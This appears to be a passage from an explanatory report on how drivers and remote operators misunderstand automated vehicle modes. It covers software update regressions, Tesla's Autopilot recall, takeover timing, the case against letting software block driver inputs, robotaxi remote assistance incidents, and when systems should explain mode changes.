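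Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found large losses in driving software. In *ContinualDrive*, they retrained two planners, programs that choose a car's path, on one group of recorded traffic situations after another. They then ran each planner through 56 simulated scenarios. To pass a scenario, the planner had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road in the right direction and make reasonable progress. The last column of the table applies the measure from Bansal and colleagues to the results.

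| Planner and type of update | Passed before | Lost | Gained | Passed after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all of it retrained | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 | 41% |
| Diffusion Planner, all of it retrained | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 | 71% |
| Diffusion Planner, small added modules trained | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 | 42% |
| The same, with stored examples of earlier situations | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 | 98% |

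Even the version in the last row failed a scenario that the old one had passed. A manufacturer that compared only totals would miss this, because the new version passed one more scenario overall. The stored examples also made much less difference when the researchers presented the groups in reverse order, because the version without them then did almost as well.

Tests on recorded drives could hide such losses. In six of 12 runs, retraining brought PlanTF's planned paths closer to those human drivers had taken. But in all 12, PlanTF drove worse in simulation, where each of its actions affected what happened next.

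Li and colleagues used research planners and an artificial series of updates, so their results do not show how often production updates cause new failures. Most of their updates made the planner worse overall, and a manufacturer with good tests would presumably reject those. A version that is better overall but worse in a few situations is more likely to reach drivers.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

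On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its cars with Autopilot, its Level 2 combination of cruise control and steering assistance. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had found that the system's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for automation that needs constant supervision. The remedy had five parts.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that steering assistance has ended | A new option ends cruise control as well, so that the car slows noticeably |
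| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text in a higher position, on the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Before the first change, a driver who accidentally nudged the wheel could cancel automatic steering while cruise control held the speed, so the car still seemed to be driving itself. With the new option, the same nudge turns off both functions, and the driver can feel the car slow down. This is a sound design because the driver does not have to look at an icon to notice that the steering is off.

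However, the update left the option off in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again, even while driving. An owner who turned it on also had to relearn the control, since Autopilot now started with one pull of the lever instead of two.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update was installed in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, though their owners may never have opened the menu.

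The regulator soon opened a second investigation into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost grip on a slippery road. The other five happened after the steering was accidentally cancelled, the problem that the optional setting was meant to solve. The regulator also ran its own tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

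These were early results, and 20 crashes among some two million cars do not show whether the recall made crashes rarer. Measuring that requires the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which the regulator asked Tesla to supply week by week. The regulator also asked how many cars had the new option switched on. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the option failed in those five crashes or the drivers had never enabled it. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that it was hard to believe much analysis had shown that the changes would improve safety.

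In the meantime, Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of the monitoring it had introduced in the recall and sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. Each change may have been an improvement, but together they make the recall's effect harder to measure, and they gave drivers more to learn.

### Quick fixes and the cost of relearning

Frequent updates can make cars safer because they let a manufacturer remove a known hazard from millions of cars without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. Tesla sent out a series of updates to a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, after cars using it hit gates, garage doors and other parked cars. The updates improved how the cars detected obstacles and recognized when a camera was blocked. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the US regulator closed its investigation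 of about 2.59 million vehicles in April 2026, citing these fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents.

Updates can also introduce hazards. Consumer Reports describes a Volvo XC90 that crashed in May 2025 after an update affected its braking, and Jeeps that lost power on the road that October after a failed update. Both manufacturers corrected the faults with further updates. Consumer Reports' experts still consider skipping updates riskier than installing them.

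That is probably right for fixes that don't change the driver's task. A driver has little to relearn when a car stops in a shorter distance. It is less clear for updates that change when the car brakes, what an icon means or how long the driver may look away, because their benefit depends partly on whether the driver finds out about the change. Manufacturers could send urgent fixes at once and save changes to the driver's task for less frequent releases with a proper explanation, but drivers would then have more to learn from each release.

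Owners may not put much effort into learning what an update changed. According to Torque News, only 27% of owners see any benefit from updates, and people who expect no benefit have little reason to study the release notes.

### Previews of new behaviour

Drivers could instead watch what the new software would do before they rely on it. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) proposes a system that runs in the background while a person drives and shows what the automation would do at each moment, such as change lanes. The system has no control of the car, so the driver can explore the automation's behavior without depending on it.

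In a test of a prototype, ten people watched three-minute videos from a driving simulator. Five saw the automation drive, and five saw previews of what it would do. All ten then predicted when the automation would change lanes in eight short scenes. The preview group made smaller timing errors, with an average score of 0.67 against 1.09, but was less confident in its predictions (0.55 against 0.78).

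The preview group's lower confidence may account for part of its better score, because the researchers weighted each person's errors by how confident they were. If they multiplied the two, hesitant people would get a lower, and so better, score for the same mistakes. Dividing each group's average score by its average confidence roughly corrects for this and shrinks the preview group's advantage from 39% to about 13%. With five people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

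The participants in the experiment did not drive, and the lane changes were the only behaviour they had to learn. The system was also new to them, so they had no old habits to overcome. The experiment gives a reason to test previews, but it is weak evidence that they would help a driver after an update.

A preview on the driver's usual roads would also rarely include the unusual situations in which new software might fail. A manufacturer could instead show drivers the situations that the old version handled and the new one does not. It would have a list of these if it counted them before release, as Li and colleagues did.

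## What happens when an operator intervenes with a wrong picture of the system?

A wrong mental model is most harmful when the operator needs to intervene. The operator may do nothing, act too late, or take an action meant for a different mode. They may also change the mode by accident, or take back one function and misjudge whether they or the machine controls the others.

### How interventions go wrong

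Sometimes the operator expects the system to act and so doesn't intervene. Suppose the example car is in hands-free mode at 70 mph when a stopped lorry comes into view in its lane. The driver sees the lorry in good time but waits for the car to brake, as it has behind every moving vehicle. In both Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the driver neither braked nor steered, although distraction is a more likely explanation than waiting for the car to brake.

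An intervention can come too late because the driver first tries to work out what the car is doing. For example, a driver in a bend at 60 mph hears a chime, looks down at the icon, and can't tell whether the car has switched to hands-on steering or stopped steering altogether. The driver then looks up to see whether the car is still following the lane. These checks take two seconds, though the driver should take the wheel in either case.

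A quick response can also be wrong for the mode the system is actually in. Suppose dirt on a car's camera switched off its steering assistance a few minutes ago, and the driver, who had both hands on the wheel, didn't notice. Before some roadworks, the driver presses the button to switch the assistance off. The camera has since cleared, so the button switches the assistance on, and the car steers along the old lane lines while the driver tries to follow the cones.

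Drivers can intervene without meaning to. Someone reaching for a dropped phone may brush the brake pedal and switch off cruise control. In the Swedish experiment, drivers who switched off Level 2 automation with a pedal noticed only after some time. Pressing the accelerator can also override automation. This happened in the fatal 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, where investigators have not established why the driver pressed it.

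In a partial takeover, the driver takes back one function and is wrong about the rest. The driver of the example car brakes briefly for a merging van, which switches off cruise control but leaves steering assistance on. Because the car stays in its lane, it still seems to be driving itself, and the driver expects it to slow for the next vehicle. Some people in the survey by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues believed this. Conversely, a firm pull on the wheel to avoid a pothole ends steering assistance but leaves cruise control on, so if the driver then lets go, the car continues at 70 mph with nobody steering.

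### What a second and a half costs

Suppose the example car is travelling at 33.4 metres per second (75 mph), the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, when its driver sees a stationary lorry. The driver starts braking after 2.5 seconds, and the car slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

- Distance before braking: 33.4 × 2.5 = 83.5 metres
- Distance while braking: 33.4² / (2 × 7) = 79.7 metres
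- Total: about 163 metres

If the driver spends another 1.5 seconds working out whether the car will brake, it travels 50 metres further before it starts to slow. Its speed at the point where it would otherwise have stopped is:

√(2 × 7 × 33.4 × 1.5) ≈ 26 m/s, or 59 mph

| Extra delay | Speed at the point where the car would have stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 34 mph |
| 1 second | 48 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 59 mph |
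| 2 seconds | 68 mph |
| 2.4 seconds or more | 75 mph, because braking has not begun |

The first half-second of delay adds the most to the impact speed because a braking car loses little speed in the first few metres and a lot in the last few. A driver who glances once at an icon could therefore crash at 34 mph instead of stopping safely.

The calculation assumes a level road, brakes that reach full force at once, and a car that holds its speed until the driver brakes. It also assumes that the driver doesn't steer around the lorry and that emergency braking doesn't activate. A wet road would lengthen the stopping distance.

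A short delay matters most when a hazard appears late, such as when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. In San Antonio, the Honda was in view for about 400 metres. Under the same assumptions, an attentive driver would have had more than nine seconds to start braking, so brief confusion about the mode could not by itself have caused that crash.

### How quickly and how well drivers take over

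Researchers have mostly studied how quickly drivers take over. They usually measure takeover time from the car's request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies estimated the effects of urgency, the time available, the type of request and what the driver was doing beforehand on takeover time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used the same data, which contained 519 mean takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

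A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), gives an average of 2.72 seconds. Its shortest and longest means are identical to those in the older data, so the two collections probably overlap and the review is not independent confirmation.

An average of study means also hides slow drivers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones. Drivers with no reason to hurry may take their time, so the longest times don't show how they would behave in an emergency. But a car that allowed everyone the average time would leave some drivers with too little, and the wide range illustrates why Eriksson and Stanton wanted researchers to report the whole distribution.

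Drivers spend some of the takeover looking at the instruments instead of the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road in manual driving but only 41.2% in automated driving. After a takeover request, the share directed at the instruments rose to 40%, then fell below 30% once the drivers had control.

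Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern among 34 people in a Level 3 simulator, whose only tasks were driving and responding to the car. While the car was driving, they looked longer at a tablet that displayed its status. This attention may have been useful, because the tablet also warned of roadworks and broken-down cars.

A driver who takes the wheel within a second may still swerve into the next lane, so researchers also measure how hard people brake and steer and how close they come to a collision. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 38 drivers heard a spoken request to take control before encountering either a pedestrian walking into the road or a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking a lane. Before the request, the drivers were having a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else.

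The type of hazard mattered more than the task. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian than with the vehicle. Azimi and colleagues timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the car had stopped or cleared the hazard, so a longer manoeuvre doesn't mean that the driver reacted more slowly. A moving pedestrian may also take longer to avoid, however alert the driver is. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes free, so the result is little evidence of how looking at a phone or navigation screen would affect them.

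### Slow drivers and mistaken drivers

Takeover studies mostly measure how slowly drivers respond, because drivers already know from the request that they must drive. Participants in the Azimi experiment heard "Please take control of the vehicle", which removes most doubt about the mode. The example car gives no such message when it fails to brake for a stationary lorry.

Average takeover times can also leave out the worst outcome, in which the driver never intervenes, because there is no time to measure. Azimi and colleagues excluded trials in which they could not identify any control input. This is reasonable for comparing manoeuvres, but the results then describe only drivers who responded.

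More warning time helps a driver who reacts slowly, but it may not help one who is wrong about what the car will do. Suppose two drivers travelling at 75 mph each see a stationary lorry 400 metres ahead. The first knows that cruise control won't brake for it, and even if she takes four seconds to start braking instead of 2.5, she has plenty of room to stop. The second believes that the car will brake, so if he sees the lorry earlier, he just waits longer for the car to act.

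The second driver can discover the mistake only when the car should have started to slow. If cruise control normally slows the car at a gentle 3 m/s², the driver would expect braking to begin about 186 metres from the lorry. If the driver still needs 2.5 seconds to respond, they must start responding at least 163 metres away. The car covers the 23 metres in between in about 0.7 seconds, so the driver has only that long to conclude that the car isn't going to brake. A driver with a foot over the pedal would respond faster and so have longer to decide, but a driver who trusts the car has little reason to keep a foot there.

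### When does human involvement do more harm than good?

If operators can make matters worse, a designer might stop them from intervening. In *Human in the Loop* (2020), the software researcher Rogério de Lemos describes a "point of no return" in the development of self-adaptive software, when people see any human involvement as more harmful than helpful. One example of harmful involvement is a driver who brakes in the middle of a manoeuvre because it looks dangerous, causing a serious crash.

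Suppose a future version of the example car swerves around a ladder on the road. Its tyres can provide at most 7 m/s² of grip, and the swerve uses 6. That leaves √(7² − 6²) ≈ 3.6 m/s² for braking. If the startled driver brakes as hard as possible, the tyres can't supply both forces, and the car may run wide into the ladder or the next lane. Stability control would reduce this danger, but the car would no longer perform the manoeuvre the software had planned.

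The driver also can't see the software's configuration, and de Lemos points out that the same action can have different results in different configurations. The problem grows as the system adapts. After many adaptations, the software may reach a failure it can't handle and pass control to a person who can't reconstruct how the system reached that state.

Whether to block an intervention depends on how often the operator is right. Consider all the times drivers act against the car in one kind of emergency. Let *w* be the share in which the driver is right, *A* the average harm from obeying a driver who is wrong, and *B* the average harm from blocking one who is right. Blocking does less harm if:

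(1 − *w*) × *A* > *w* × *B*

If *B* is four times *A*, blocking is better only when drivers are right less than 20% of the time. That might be true of a startled driver in the last half-second of a swerve, but it is much less likely to be true of one who has been watching a stopped lorry for several seconds.

The strongest reason against letting software block an operator's input is that the software may have failed without detecting the failure. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors did not detect the stationary Hyundai until just before impact. If the driver had braked three seconds earlier, the software would have had no evidence that braking was necessary. A rule that let the car ignore seemingly unnecessary braking could have blocked the one action that would have helped.

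The car's failure to detect some hazards also makes *w* hard to measure. If a manufacturer uses the car's own record of its surroundings to judge whether drivers were right, it will count correct responses to undetected hazards as mistakes. It would need independent evidence, such as people reviewing the video, to avoid this bias.

De Lemos draws on aircraft accidents to argue that operators need to know the system's configuration. In the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, faulty speed readings disrupted the autopilot, and the pilot misunderstood the situation so badly that attempts to recover the aircraft did not match what the instruments showed. But other crews had coped with similar sensor failures, and the automation could not have continued without a pilot.

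De Lemos also describes the 737 MAX pilots' actions as futile because they did not know about MCAS. However, the crew of the flight before the Lion Air crash did not know about it either, and they stopped it with the cutout switches. A simple off switch can help even an operator who misunderstands the function it disables, provided that they can still control the machine afterwards. On the Ethiopian flight, using the same switches left the pilots relying on a trim wheel they could not turn.

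Blocking also adds a rule the operator has to know. It violates the property Byrnes and Sturton call operator authority, because pressing a pedal no longer always has the same result. A driver whose brake pedal does nothing for a second may conclude that the brakes have failed, much as the crew of the USS John S. McCain thought their steering had failed.

A narrower restriction is easier to defend than a complete block. The BMW that TNO tested accepts the accelerator at Level 3 only if the driver is holding the wheel, which guards against an accidental press. Restricting the accelerator is usually less risky than restricting the brake, since a needless stop tends to do less damage than needless speed, although a driver may have to accelerate off a level crossing. A complete block is easiest to justify during a very short manoeuvre, when a human response would come too late to help. In other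 situations, the software may have missed something, which is a reason to leave the driver a way to intervene. De Lemos cites a 2018 *Nature* article by Nunes, Reimer and Coughlin titled "People must retain control of autonomous vehicles".

### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no driver to intervene, so when the software cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who may be hundreds of miles away. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and the other six described assistants with quite different powers.

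| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph |
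| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car, reboot its systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Waymo wrote that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's cars accept direct remote control only after checking the connection and their own condition, so they already block some human commands.

Remote staff can see more of what the software plans to do than most drivers can. According to Zoox's letter, its staff see what the vehicle detects and what it plans to do next. Motional's staff receive exterior camera and sensor views, a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The companies wrote much less about whether staff can see which functions have degraded or which software version is running. This information matters less to someone answering a question about a blocked road than to someone steering.

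Remote assistants have little time to build up a picture of the system. Waymo's staff answer a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then wait for a request from another, rather than watching particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who could arrive early, these assistants join in the middle of a problem. The car's software may also have resolved the request before an assistant answers, which Waymo says happens with the vast majority of requests.

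Remote assistants need to know different things as the software changes. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, after Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share had fallen to about 6%. Zoox gives its staff extra training when their tools change or the service area grows.

Remote operators' picture of the road is also slightly out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only company whose staff drive remotely, gave no figure. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

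### What has gone wrong so far

A remote operator's advice can cause an error even when the operator isn't driving the car. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary findings that an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus picking up children on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

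The assistant was wrong about the road, not the software's mode, and the NTSB has not yet determined why. But the incident exposes a weakness in the companies' main safeguard, the vehicle's ability to reject unsafe advice. This safeguard works if the vehicle can detect the danger itself, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was approaching. It is much less useful when the vehicle requests help because it can't determine whether there is a danger. Markey's staff also argue that the incident casts doubt on the safeguard.

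Some Tesla crashes involved mistakes by people driving the cars remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three such crashes in federal filings, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises Electrek's later report on two more.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
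| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two cars each had a safety monitor on board who had asked for help, so someone with a direct view was present when the remote operator hit the obstacle. Tesla called the stump in Houston "hidden", which suggests that the operator could not see it. The published accounts don't establish what any of the operators believed about the car, so these crashes are stronger evidence of the difficulty of remote driving than of mode confusion. All five happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which reduces the damage from mistakes but doesn't prevent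 them.

Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. That is close to inevitable in a database of crashes, because a successful rescue would not appear in it. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote takeovers.

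The same gap affects the whole industry, since all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. To answer it, researchers would need to know how many requests assistants handle, how often assistants give a wrong answer, and how often the vehicle follows it.

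## What should the system tell its operator, and when?

For any state change, the system can show the new state for as long as it lasts, announce the change, ask for the operator's consent first, explain the change, or stay silent. The right option depends on whether the operator is likely to mistake which mode is active, misunderstand what a known mode does, or be wrong about whether a function exists.

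| Option | In the example car | Error it can correct | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it continuously | "Hold the wheel" stays on the instrument panel throughout hands-on steering | Wrong about the active mode | Works only if the driver looks |
| Announce it | A chime and a vibrating wheel mark the end of hands-free mode | Wrong about the active mode, at the moment it changes | Over in a second, and annoying if frequent |
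| Ask consent first | The driver must press a button before cruise control adopts a shorter gap | Unaware that a function exists | Too slow in an emergency |
| Explain it | A message states that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Misunderstanding a known mode, or unaware of a function | Takes time to read |
| Stay silent | Voice control adjusts to the driver's accent | None | Safe only if the change does not affect the driver's task |

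A designer can combine these options. When a lane line fades, the driver has to act within seconds, so the car needs a chime and a lasting instruction, and it can give the reason later. A gradual change in following distance is never urgent, so the car can ask for consent when it is parked. New software also allows time for an explanation or for the previews described earlier.

None of the five does much about overreliance, which calls for other measures, such as checking where the driver is looking.

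### Displays, sound and vibration

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews 103 papers on how machines show their mode. Most displays use words, often with icons, but designers have not agreed on which words to use. Cars use labels such as "assist" and "auto", while robots use "supervised" or "inspection".

A driver who sees a label like "assist" has to remember whether they must hold the wheel. They don't have to remember this if the system gives an instruction, such as the Ford's message to hold the wheel. The San Antonio driver obeyed that message promptly both times.

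Sound and vibration can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. Of the 42 driving papers in the review, 13 described signals that use more than one sense, including chimes, vibrating seats and steering wheels, and small tilting movements of the car. One display released scents. Aircraft designers reserve sound for critical situations because cockpits are noisy.

A brief signal does not help an operator who misses it, as happened with the one-second chirp on the Royal Majesty. A chime therefore needs a lasting display as well, placed where the operator already looks. Even then, some drivers will miss the change, as some did in the 2020 on-road study described earlier.

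It is hard to say how much vibration adds in everyday driving, because most of the studies in the review took place in simulators or laboratories. The reviewers found only one long-term study of everyday use, Endsley's six months with a Tesla. A driver who notices a vibrating seat in a one-hour experiment may ignore it after a year.

### A clearer display and the same mistakes

Novakazi and colleagues counted the errors that their 16 drivers in Gothenburg made with the older display and with the redesigned one. Each driver used one display for half the route and the other for the rest, in random order.

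| Type of error | Older display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to do what the car required | 2 | 0 |
| Did something wrong or unnecessary | 19 | 18 |
| Confused the modes | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 33 |

The increase in mode confusion does not show that the redesign made matters worse. All 25 cases came from eight drivers, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare how well the displays worked. They also counted some harmless behaviour as confusion, such as holding the wheel at Level 3. But if the redesign had solved the problem, mode confusion should have clearly dropped rather than risen.

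The researchers traced 24 of the 25 cases to drivers misunderstanding what each mode was for. Many of the wrong or unnecessary actions came from expectations drivers already had. One had read about automated driving in cities and wanted to use Level 3 there. Another said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere", although the instructions before the drive had limited Level 3 to certain roads.

In the two failures to act, the drivers responded to the takeover request by adjusting their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that returned control. A message naming the buttons could have fixed this simpler problem without changing the drivers' beliefs about automation.

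Novakazi and colleagues conclude that display design cannot be the only remedy, and recommend public education and more standardised systems. The experiment supports the first point better than the second. Every driver had received written and spoken instructions, so that kind of education had already failed for some of them. The researchers also had to use judgement to assign each error a single main cause, based on video and what drivers said. The experiment found one redesign unsuccessful after about 20 minutes of use, but a better one might still work.

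The system could correct the belief when the driver acts on it, though this is untested. If a driver presses the Level 3 button in a city, the display could show "Only on motorways" instead of giving no response. The driver would learn the rule when they wanted to use Level 3.

### When is an explanation worth its cost?

Explanations take time, and an operator who reads one may still make a bad decision. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) therefore treat explaining as an action that a self-adaptive system can choose or reject. They describe each possible explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, such as the time it takes, and calculate whether giving it would improve the overall result.

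A simplified version needs four numbers. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the operator intervenes correctly without the explanation, *p*₁ the chance with it, *L* the loss that a correct intervention avoids, and *C* the cost of the delay. The system should explain if:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *C*

Suppose dirt is building up on the example car's camera, and the driver has to decide whether to take over. The driver decides correctly 60% of the time with only a warning light and 80% of the time with a sentence about the camera. If a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units, the sentence reduces the expected loss by (0.8 − 0.6) × 100 = 20 units.

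- On a straight, empty road, reading the sentence costs 5 units, so the car should explain.
- Just before a bend, the delay costs 30 units, so it should not. "Steer now" is enough, and the reason can follow later.

The explanation isn't worth giving if the delay does more than 20 units of harm. If only half of drivers would read it, the average rise is 0.1 and the limit drops to 10. An explanation that confuses people, so that *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, isn't worth giving even if the delay does no harm.

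The full method uses a probabilistic model checker, which assigns a probability to each possible step and can calculate the expected result of each strategy. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a news website that may be under attack, where the operator carries out some of the adaptations. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the framework on a realistic industrial control system.

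A car maker would find *p*₁ − *p*₀, the improvement in the driver's judgement, the hardest quantity to estimate. A model checker can compute the consequences of a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but someone has to test whether the driver's judgement actually improves by that much.

### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes an experiment that found a large improvement. Each participant received a set of priorities for speed, safety and not intruding on private offices, and had to decide whether a robot's route through a building was the best one for those priorities. The robot sometimes followed different priorities, which the participants could not see.

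All participants saw the route and its expected results, for example five minutes and 0.2 expected collisions. One group of 49 also saw an alternative that the robot had rejected and the reason, such as a four-minute route that would have raised expected collisions to 0.4 and disturbed the offices more. The other 50 did not see this comparison.

The slides report that people given explanations were 3.8 times more likely to judge correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is almost certainly a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If people without explanations judged correctly 60% of the time, their odds would be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 3.8 gives odds of 5.7, or a probability of 5.7/6.7 = 85%. The ends of the interval give 75% and 91%, so even the low estimate would be a useful gain.

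People who received no explanations tended to agree with the robot, which was harmful when its priorities differed from theirs. People who received explanations were also more confident, by 0.42 points on a five-point scale. The 2020 paper *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* reports the same pattern, apparently from the same experiment rather than a replication.

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe found no such benefit. Their participants had to judge whether a machine-learning aid for maintenance decisions weighed the evidence in line with best practice. Revealing more about the aid's reasoning made no significant difference to their assessments, reliance, trust or workload. This result counts against assuming that more openness always helps, though it does not prove that the information had no effect.

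The comparison with a rejected alternative may explain the better result, because it gave people something concrete to check against their priorities, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither experiment resembles the situation of a driver with two seconds to act, so both are better evidence for explanations given before or after a trip than for those given during an emergency.

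### Systems that explain themselves

A manufacturer can write explanations in advance for a fixed list of mode changes, but a system that composes configurations as it runs would have to produce its own explanations. Researchers call this self-explainability. The system detects that something needs explaining, works out the cause and presents it in a form that suits the audience.

One design copies the adaptation loop, with the steps monitor, analyse, build and explain. The example car would detect its switch to hands-on steering at the stretch of worn paint, trace it to the missing left line, build a message and display it. A complete account would include several seconds of camera readings, but the driver needs something closer to "Left lane line lost. Hold the wheel."

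Research on self-explaining systems is at an early stage. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, June 2026) reviewed 105 papers, selected from 507. Most described concepts, and few included practical implementations. There was also no standard way to evaluate an explanation, so developers have little basis for choosing between methods. The search ended in April 2025, so the review misses more recent systems.

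Computing the explanation can also take too long. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods for explaining software that had learned to move bicycles between five simulated docking stations. Each method looks for a similar situation in which the software would have acted differently.

The fastest of the four methods took less than a millisecond per explanation, but it first needed many hours of training. Only 82% of its explanations described possible situations. The rest broke a basic rule, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. The other three methods always described possible situations but took 35 to 191 seconds on average. That is far too slow for explaining a change of steering mode, though it might suit a summary at the end of a trip.

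### Preparing people before a task reaches them

Some state changes are predictable, so the system can tell the operator about them early. The example car's map shows where the hands-free network ends. A minute's notice would give the driver time to put down a coffee and look at the traffic.

Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, extend the earlier calculation to such notices. An interrupted person may start a task before they understand its context, and advance notice can help them prepare. Whether a notice is worth sending depends on how well trained the operator is, how likely they are to ignore it, and the state of the system and its surroundings. The method also determines what form the notice should take. The paper's example is a team of people and robots delivering goods.

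Remote assistants for driverless taxis might benefit more from early notice than drivers do, since they join in the middle of a problem. If a car approaching a closed street alerted an assistant early, the assistant could study the scene before having to answer. But Waymo reports that many such problems resolve themselves, so early notices would also waste a lot of attention.

Dönmez Özkan and colleagues likewise see prediction as a promising way to reduce the need for separate mode indicators. But prediction cannot help with sudden changes, such as those caused by a splash of mud. If a car usually announces changes in advance, its driver could also come to assume that nothing will change without an announcement.

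### Adding a model of the human to the adaptation loop

To decide whether an operator needs a message, the managing system needs some estimate of what they are doing and already know. The proposal to involve people in every step of the loop gets this estimate from models of the human that the software updates as it runs.

*Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) develops nine such models for drones that assist in emergencies. One estimates how mentally busy the operator is so that a drone can adapt accordingly. Another handles joint decisions, including cases where the person and the drone reach different conclusions.

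Suppose three drones are searching a river and one of them detects what may be a person in the water. The steps of the loop could then work as follows:

1. Monitor. The software records the sighting, and also that the operator is busy steering another drone around a bridge.
2. Analyse. It estimates how certain the sighting is and whether the operator has time to check it.
3. Plan. The drone can circle and send a picture, or continue searching and ask later. A probable sighting justifies the interruption.
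4. Execute. The drone circles, the display shows why, and the operator confirms the sighting or sends the drone on.

The displays must also keep up with the drones. Operators often act on old information because of delays in receiving data and deciding what to do. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres during a three-second delay. The proposal therefore calls for live views instead of snapshots.

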